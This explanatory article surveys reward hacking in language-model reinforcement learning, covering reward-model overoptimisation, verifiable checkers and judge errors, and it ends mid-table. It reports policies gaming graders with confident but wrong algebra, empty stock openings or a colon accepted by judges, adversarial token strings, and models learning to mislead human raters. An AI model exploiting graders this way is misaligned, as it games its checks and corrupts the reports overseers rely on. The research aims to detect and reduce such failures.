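# Reward hacking of learned reward models and of verifiable checkers

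## Policies, rewards and the two kinds of grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Developers use it on large language models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The score is the reward, and whatever produces it is the grader.

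Learned graders are neural networks trained to judge responses. Checkers are ordinary programs that compare a response with a known answer, run it against tests or check it as a formal proof. Both kinds of grader make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever earns reward, including responses rewarded by mistake. A policy's reward can therefore keep rising while its work gets worse, which is called reward hacking.

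### One training step

A widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one step, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt and the grader gives each a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average of its group. Responses above the average become likelier, and responses below it become less likely. The size of the push is the advantage, A:

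A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four responses to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, because every reward lies 0.5 from the mean. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.87 instead, with the same effect.) In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or fragment of a word) gets the advantage of the whole response.

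Each response's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. If only one response in four earns a reward, its advantage is about +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so a rare success moves the policy more than a common one. The policy moves just as much if the rewarded response is wrong. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, note that such groups are common even when the grader is correct.

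*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a training run that repeated this step 10,400 times, each time grading 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per step. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Programs supplied the rewards in that run, whereas a learned grader supplied them in *DeepSeekMath*. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because correctness enters the formula only through the grader's rewards.

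### Learned graders

The most common learned grader is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the response that an annotator preferred labeled in each pair.

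To turn these choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference in strength:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the response leads by one point. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of this probability, over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so correcting wrongly ranked pairs reduces the loss most.

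As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means that annotators like those who labelled the data would probably prefer the response to one with a score of 2, not that the response is right. Annotators can also be language models. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had one of its own language models compare each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset to limit length bias.

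Some reward models learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a response ends in the correct answer. A program often supplies its labels, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but the policy then trains against a network that has learned to predict those labels, not against the program itself. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution. In the version Lambert describes, each step is labelled correct, neutral or incorrect on its own, regardless of whether it leads toward the right answer.

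A language-model judge usually needs no special training. The developer writes a prompt with the question, the criteria and, where one exists, the correct answer, and a program converts the judge's written verdict into a reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that judges are attractive because they can grade answers that have many correct forms, such as proofs in ordinary prose, and can weigh clarity along with correctness. The paper counts a judge with access to the correct answer as a kind of verifier. But because its verdict still comes from a trained network, such a judge belongs with the learned graders when considering what can go wrong.

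### Checkers

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of openly released language models. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning has long rewarded only verified success, and that earlier work had already trained language models this way on mathematics. Their method keeps the training objective of learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a deterministic function, which always gives the same response the same reward. The reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other.

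The function takes one of three forms in most work.

- An answer match extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Lambert and colleagues took the last number in the response and compared it with the answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* required the model to put its final answer in a box, which makes the extraction more reliable.
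- Unit tests apply to code. The checker runs the submitted program on prepared inputs and compares what comes out with the expected results.
- A proof check applies to mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the rules and that the proof establishes the formal statement.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that, with rewards of 1 and 0, training maximises the probability that the checker accepts a response, averaged over prompts. This equals the probability of a correct response only if all the checker's verdicts are correct.

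### Right and wrong verdicts

Any verdict of accept or reject has one of four outcomes.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Response is wrong | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. For example, a checker that compares strings falsely rejects "0.5" if its answer key has "1/2". A grader with no false acceptances is sound, and one with no false rejections is complete. What counts as wrong depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached by flawed steps. Accepting it is a false acceptance if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

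The false-acceptance and false-rejection rates don't account for how often the policy is right, which can matter more than either rate. Suppose these rates are 4% and 10%. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, 1,000 responses yield 450 rewards for correct answers and 20 for wrong ones. On a problem that it solves 2% of the time, they yield 18 rewards for correct answers and about 39 for wrong ones. So a grader that looks accurate on easy problems can give most of its rewards to wrong answers on hard ones.

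### Intended reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The intended reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of whether a response does the job. Nobody can compute it for every response, so training uses the proxy reward, which is the score the grader actually gives. Ackermann and colleagues apply the word "proxy" to reward models, judges and rule-based checks.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average intended reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although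 the owner would rather have those two rooms cleaned. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores only the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so leaving something out of a reward can be harmless. However, Skalse and colleagues also proved that once policies may mix their actions in any proportions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant.

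Language models mix their responses in this way, so the result applies to checkers too. Suppose a checker accepts one particular wrong response and rejects every other wrong response. A policy that is correct 90% of the time and otherwise gives a rejected answer has a proxy reward of 0.9 and an intended reward of 0.9. A policy that always gives the accepted wrong response has a proxy reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0, so the checker is hackable under the definition. The definition does not determine whether training would ever move a policy from the first behavior to the second, because that depends on how often the policy already produces the accepted wrong response. A checker's error is exploitable if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce that response.

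Researchers do not fully agree on when hacking has occurred. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses what is probably the most common definition, in which the reward the policy is trained on (the proxy) rises while the true reward falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the proxy must also have been a reasonable stand-in to begin with, since a fall in true reward under a worthless proxy is just the result of a badly chosen objective. It adds that the definition should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The common definition is easier to apply to a training run because it needs only the curves of the two rewards. However, it leaves out runs in which the proxy rises and the true reward stalls, which Gupta and Joshi record separately as plateaus. Overoptimisation is the related term for training so hard against a proxy that the true reward declines.

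### How far the policy has moved

A grader tested on the responses of the starting model may be much less accurate on those of a model that has changed a great deal. Researchers therefore track the distance between the two, and the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is an average over responses drawn from the current policy:

KL = average of log(current probability of the response / starting probability of the response)

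If the two models are identical, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. Suppose the starting model gives two responses probabilities of 50% each and training shifts them to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If training shifts them to 99% and 1%, it is about 0.64.

Many training methods subtract this quantity from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) sets out a form in which the policy maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) restates the known result that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. When β is 1, the odds of a response with a reward of 1 against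 a response with a reward of 0 rise by a factor of 2.7. When β is 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 22,000. Two responses with the same reward keep their starting odds against each other, whatever β is.

The penalty holds the policy back from good changes as well as bad ones. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, and they warn that doing the same with reward models and judges invites reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* kept a very weak penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured distance from the original policy. Distance still matters with a checker. In the *Tülu 3* experiments, policies that moved further under checker rewards typically had lower average scores across the whole set of evaluations.

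### The claim about deterministic graders

DeepSeek chose programs over neural reward models to grade its reasoning tasks because it had seen the neural models hacked in large-scale training. Gupta and Joshi cite two stronger claims for checkers. In an earlier survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The developers of PRIME, a method for training with process rewards, call exact match unhackable.

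These statements rest on the claim that fluent nonsense cannot earn a high score from a deterministic grader. A confident tone or well-organised false reasoning may raise the score from a reward model or a judge, but it does not change whether two numbers are equal or whether a program passes its tests. The open questions are whether the claim is true and what is lost by training only on tasks that such a grader can score.

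## Why optimising against a learned reward model eventually fails

Developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, usually between responses from the model they are about to train. Its scores are roughly right for similar responses. Training then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent among the comparisons. The highest-scoring of these are disproportionately ones the reward model overrates.

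*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of this effect. It used a small reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many answers to a question, and a much larger reward model, standing in for the truth, to score the answer picked. Averaged over many questions, the large model's score first rises and then falls as the number of answers grows. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the small model and 0.48 from the large one. Among 100 answers, the winner was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. A single question does not follow the average trend smoothly, and among 30,000 answers the winner was a pothole, which scored 0.55 from the large model.

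### Selection for noise

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant published a classification of its forms in 2018, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models. The mildest form, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error. Suppose that the proxy reward is the intended reward plus an error unrelated to quality, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. A response with a proxy reward of s then has an expected intended reward of

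s × variance of intended reward / (variance of intended reward + variance of error)

If the error and the intended reward have equal variance, a response that scores 2 has an average intended reward of 1, and the rest is error. A response that scores 4 has an average intended reward of 2. If the error has four times the variance of the intended reward, that average drops to 0.8 for a score of 4. Noise of this sort wastes much of the optimisation effort, but it cannot make the intended reward fall, because the fraction of the score that reflects intended reward is always positive, so a higher score always means a better response on average.

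A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then adds words without adding information. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart, following the same classification, and expect it to affect the curves much as noise does.

The effect of noise in a reward model depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compared light-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks at least exponentially with their size, with heavy-tailed ones, whose probability shrinks more slowly. They proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, stronger optimisation raises the intended reward without limit. With independent heavy-tailed errors,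 selecting ever higher scores eventually returns the intended reward to its starting average, because an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error, which carries no information about quality.

The two openly available reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined do not seem to have such heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 passages written by a chat model were close to a normal distribution, and so were the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the fall in earlier experiments probably came from errors that depend on quality, although they allow that the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails.

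### Failure outside the fitted range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern the reward model learned fails outside the range of its training data. Suppose all the compared answers are between 50 and 200 words long, and the longer answer is nearly always better. The reward model can learn that longer is better and make almost no mistakes on these comparisons. If it extends the pattern beyond this range, it will score a 2,000-word answer even higher, though readers would find it tiresome. The error is no longer independent of policy training, because it grows as training pushes the policy towards longer answers. The intended reward can therefore fall below its starting point.

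Gao and colleagues had seen policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better. They attributed most of the fall in their own curves to extremal Goodhart, but inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not measure it separately. The classification also includes adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

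### Measuring the rise and fall

A direct test would need people to label new responses at every stage of optimisation. To avoid the cost, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's gold score at any point.

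They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the original ones, and the divergence between the two has a simple formula:

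KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Larger values of n mean stronger optimisation. The researchers measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas described the gain in the gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithms are natural, and R is 0 for the starting policy. α describes the rate of gain, and β describes how strongly that gain is eventually reversed. Both depend on the optimisation method and can vary with the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart, since noise makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score. They link β mainly to extremal Goodhart.

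The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose both formulas by trying several forms and keeping those that fitted best, not by deriving them from a theory.

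Both curves peak where their slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance of the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it is β times that distance. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

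With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Responses sampled (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Sampling 22,000 responses per prompt gives the same quality as sampling six. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer could not detect this from the score.

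The KL divergences for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. They also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is weak evidence that stronger policies do not exploit a reward model more, because they tested only two sizes.

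The gold model is itself a learned grader, so the curves don't measure any difference between its scores and what people want. It may also share mistakes with the proxies. If so, the gold score would not reflect some of the damage, and true quality could peak earlier than the curves show.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced this rise and fall with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy of 1.3 billion. The pattern also appears in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods, which have no separate reward model. They train the policy directly on the comparisons, and the change in a response's log probability serves as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters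 to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the share of comparisons that the models' summaries won rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with loose limits on the divergence often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a rise followed by a fall than for any particular equation.

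### Why a low test error is not enough

Before training, developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons. This test measures average accuracy over responses from one distribution, whereas optimisation searches for the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one bad response in a million, to which it gives the highest score. A test on 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses and has about a 2% chance of including the bad one. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1 million has a 63% chance of generating it, and always selects it when it does. A policy that always gave this response would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the starting model.

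A reward model's errors can mislead selection even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean. To the other scores it adds a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only responses that score above 4 gives an average quality of about 0.32, compared with about 0.74 for those that score above 1, so stricter selection makes the result worse. Responses with quality above 4 are so rare that they make up fewer than 1 in 500 of those scoring above 4. The rest are middling responses with large positive errors.

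*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a theoretical result from Zhu and colleagues (2023) on reward models trained on comparisons. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. The estimated reward then converges on the true reward as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting estimate can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough. Good average accuracy therefore needs to be combined with some caution about responses with little data.

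Experiments disagree on how well a reward model's test error predicts the results of optimising against it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or training data. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of the reward implied by a policy and the quality of its summaries. One of their three methods seemed to show a weak relation, but it disappeared when they compared only models of the same size. Their rewards were built into the policies, so the result may not carry over to separate reward models. Even where a lower test loss predicts a better outcome, it does not show how far the policy can move before quality declines.

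A more direct check is to test the reward model on what the policy currently produces. In a synthetic experiment, Ackermann and colleagues had a gold model label new responses during training and calculated the proxy's loss on them. The loss rose and fell during a run, which a test set collected beforehand could not have shown. With human annotators, the same check would require new labels each time.

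### Larger reward models and more data

A larger reward model helps mainly by delaying the decline. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the same α fit every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from a distance of about 20 to about 55 and roughly doubles its height. No proxy they tested was large enough to eliminate the decline.

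More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. A proxy trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, while one trained for a single pass over 8,000 comparisons reached 0.655.

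New comparisons can also come from the policy as it changes. If developers divide a run into k equal stretches and train a new reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, a run to d = 10 gains 4.2 with a single reward model and 7.7 with four in succession. The improvement comes entirely from the β term, since new data of this kind doesn't reduce the noise behind α. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and it assumes that both coefficients stay the same across reward models.

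They did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality. Two limits apply to any policy. It cannot gain more than its distance from the starting model permits, which reproduces the initial growth with the square root of the KL divergence. It also cannot gain more than the comparisons can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

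This limit rises very slowly with more data. If every response in the data is relevant to the prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. The law adds a practical rule to the earlier work, which is that the distance should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Stopping earlier leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while going further risks overoptimisation. The law supplements the earlier formulas because it limits the gain but does not describe the decline beyond that limit.

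Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M. The experiment clearly supports very slow growth but is weaker evidence for the exact formula. With noisy labels, which are closer to human labels, the fits were looser, at about 95% to 96%.

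The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so more varied prompts may account for some of the improvement. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and used no human labels.

### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and be wary of responses they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five at a time on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

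Suppose that five reward models each give one response a score of 2, and give another response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Both responses average 2, so one outlier can give an ordinary response the same average as a better one. Taking the lowest score instead gives 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Subtracting half the variance from the average, the setting that worked best in the paper, gives 2 and 0.

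The experiments followed the synthetic design with a gold model, but in some of them the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, they saw no decline under best-of-n up to n = 12,500. That corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8.4, so the result does not rule out a decline at higher divergences. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

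An ensemble offers no protection against a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that several kinds of reward hacking survived for this reason. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but still did not eliminate the problem. Coste and colleagues used members that shared their pretraining, which makes common errors more likely. Their gold model was also a trained network, so it may have missed errors that people would have noticed.

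Compute is a lesser obstacle to using ensembles. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* replaced three separate reward models with one network that had three output layers, and reached a similar gold score. This makes ensembles of large reward models practical, but output layers that share a network also share most of their potential errors.

### Penalties on distance

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data, because the reward model may fail far from it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. At the same divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy scores and therefore a wider gap between proxy and gold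 scores. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

When Coste and colleagues relied on the penalty alone, with a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and the policy lost a good deal of performance as a result. When they combined the penalty with a conservative ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss.

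The penalty also has a theoretical weakness, because rare events add little to it. Suppose a policy copies the starting model, except that one response in a thousand is one that earns a proxy reward of a million and that the starting model would produce once in a billion. The policy's KL divergence is only about 0.013, yet the rare response adds 1,000 to its average reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, policies can reach any average reward at a divergence as close to zero as desired, with no gain in quality. When they searched for such responses in one open reward model, they found nothing comparable. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13 and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. The problem cannot arise with a bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 that a checker gives.

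More recent results are more favourable to the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the final win rate against reference answers was 44.2% without any penalty and 52.8% with a KL penalty. Both figures include early stopping, so the penalty must have provided some further benefit in this setting. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so some of its biases may have gone unnoticed.

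The same researchers raised the win rate further, to 59.2%, by penalising the size of the training gradient instead of the distance. The gradient measures how sharply the expected reward changes as the model's weights change, so the penalty steers training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward. They argue that narrow peaks are often errors, because small changes to a response should rarely change its quality much. With this penalty, a policy can move far from its starting point as long as it stays where the reward model is reliable. Their proof assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not. The penalty could also miss reward model errors that cover a broad region without a sharp peak.

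## The text that learned graders wrongly accept

The curves of proxy and gold scores show when a policy starts to exploit its grader's errors, but they don't show what the policy writes at that point. Researchers who read the outputs found two very different kinds of text. The first is fluent nonsense, which is well formed and confident but wrong, such as a page of tidy algebra that leads to a false result. The second is empty text, which gives no answer and can be a punctuation mark, a run of gibberish, or a stock opening with no solution after it.

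Fluent nonsense can fool people as well as models, because finding the mistake takes time and skill. But some language-model judges also accept a lone colon as the solution to a maths problem, which no attentive reader would, so persuasive writing cannot explain all the errors of learned graders. A broader explanation is that these graders respond to features that accompanied correctness in their training data, and incorrect responses can have those features too.

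### What reward models respond to

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores that leading reward models gave to solutions, while altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them considerably. This means the models mostly judge whether a solution is internally consistent, so they may accept a wrong solution that is consistent.

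Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, show a similar pattern. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) edited existing solutions or their questions and measured the change in score, where scores range from 0 to 1. It tested two open models with 7 billion parameters each, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from the Skywork family. Removing the question lowered the average score by 0.07 under the Qwen model and 0.20 under the Skywork model. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered the score by 0.85 under Qwen and 0.45 under Skywork. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 under Qwen but only 0.15 under Skywork.

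Rephrasing a solution without changing its mathematics lowered the average score by no more than 0.02, which suggests that wording barely affects either model's scores. However, training a policy against such models gave a different result.

### Rephrasing a trained policy's answers

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2024 AIME problems, with a small Skywork process reward model as the only source of reward. The policy's average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or roughly one problem in 30.

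To find out how much of the gain came from wording, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's answers to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's rephrased answers. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395).

The other 57% may come from features that survive rephrasing, such as elaborate but flawed chains of steps. It does not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed so low. The 43% figure is also approximate, because the researchers give no scores for rephrased answers from the untrained policy. Part of the drop could occur when any text is rephrased, although that effect was tiny in their earlier test. The policy was also too small to solve more than a few of these problems, so the grader had very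 little correct work to reward. A stronger policy might have achieved more of its gain through correct solutions.

With the Qwen model as grader, the same kind of policy learned to write text with no mathematical content instead. Within 100 training steps, its average score reached 1.0 and its accuracy fell to zero, because it answered with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the researchers scored each response by its lowest-scoring step. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step, so the grader's verdict on it was defensible, and the mistake was to treat the absence of errors as a solution.

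The Qwen model gave perfect scores to a policy with no correct answers, although a separate test had suggested that it was safer than the small Skywork model. In that test, the researchers optimised strings of tokens to raise the score, then added them to eight flawed solutions not used in the optimisation. The strings raised the average score that the Skywork model gave from 0.305 to 0.924 and slightly lowered the Qwen model's.

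### Persuading human raters

People who rate responses also make mistakes, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward errors they miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues investigated whether training on human feedback makes this worse. They gave people typically 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct, then compared the verdicts with known labels.

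Training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. The raters' false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models wrote less readable code with fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some of the programs passed every test the raters devised but were still partly wrong.

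Later work has undermined these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and experiments. They attribute a large part of the findings to major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which remains plausible, but the 2024 figures do not reliably measure its effect.

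### Judges that accept a colon

A language-model judge can be fooled even when its prompt contains the correct answer and it only has to compare two answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as judge. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model surged, despite a KL penalty.

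The researchers then gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with the same two-word heading introducing a thought process, with nothing after it. Nearly all its other outputs were similar opening phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct. A policy that solved half its problems and was rewarded for every correct answer would have averaged only 0.5 per response, so under this judge the heading alone earned more reward than honest attempts.

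Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges ten fixed responses, none of which contained an answer. Any acceptance was therefore an error. Four responses were a blank or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings, including the word "solution" in four languages. The questions came from five test sets, two on general subjects and three on mathematics. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the response. The instructions for general-purpose judges required them to reply with only YES or NO, and to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

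| Judge | Average false-acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
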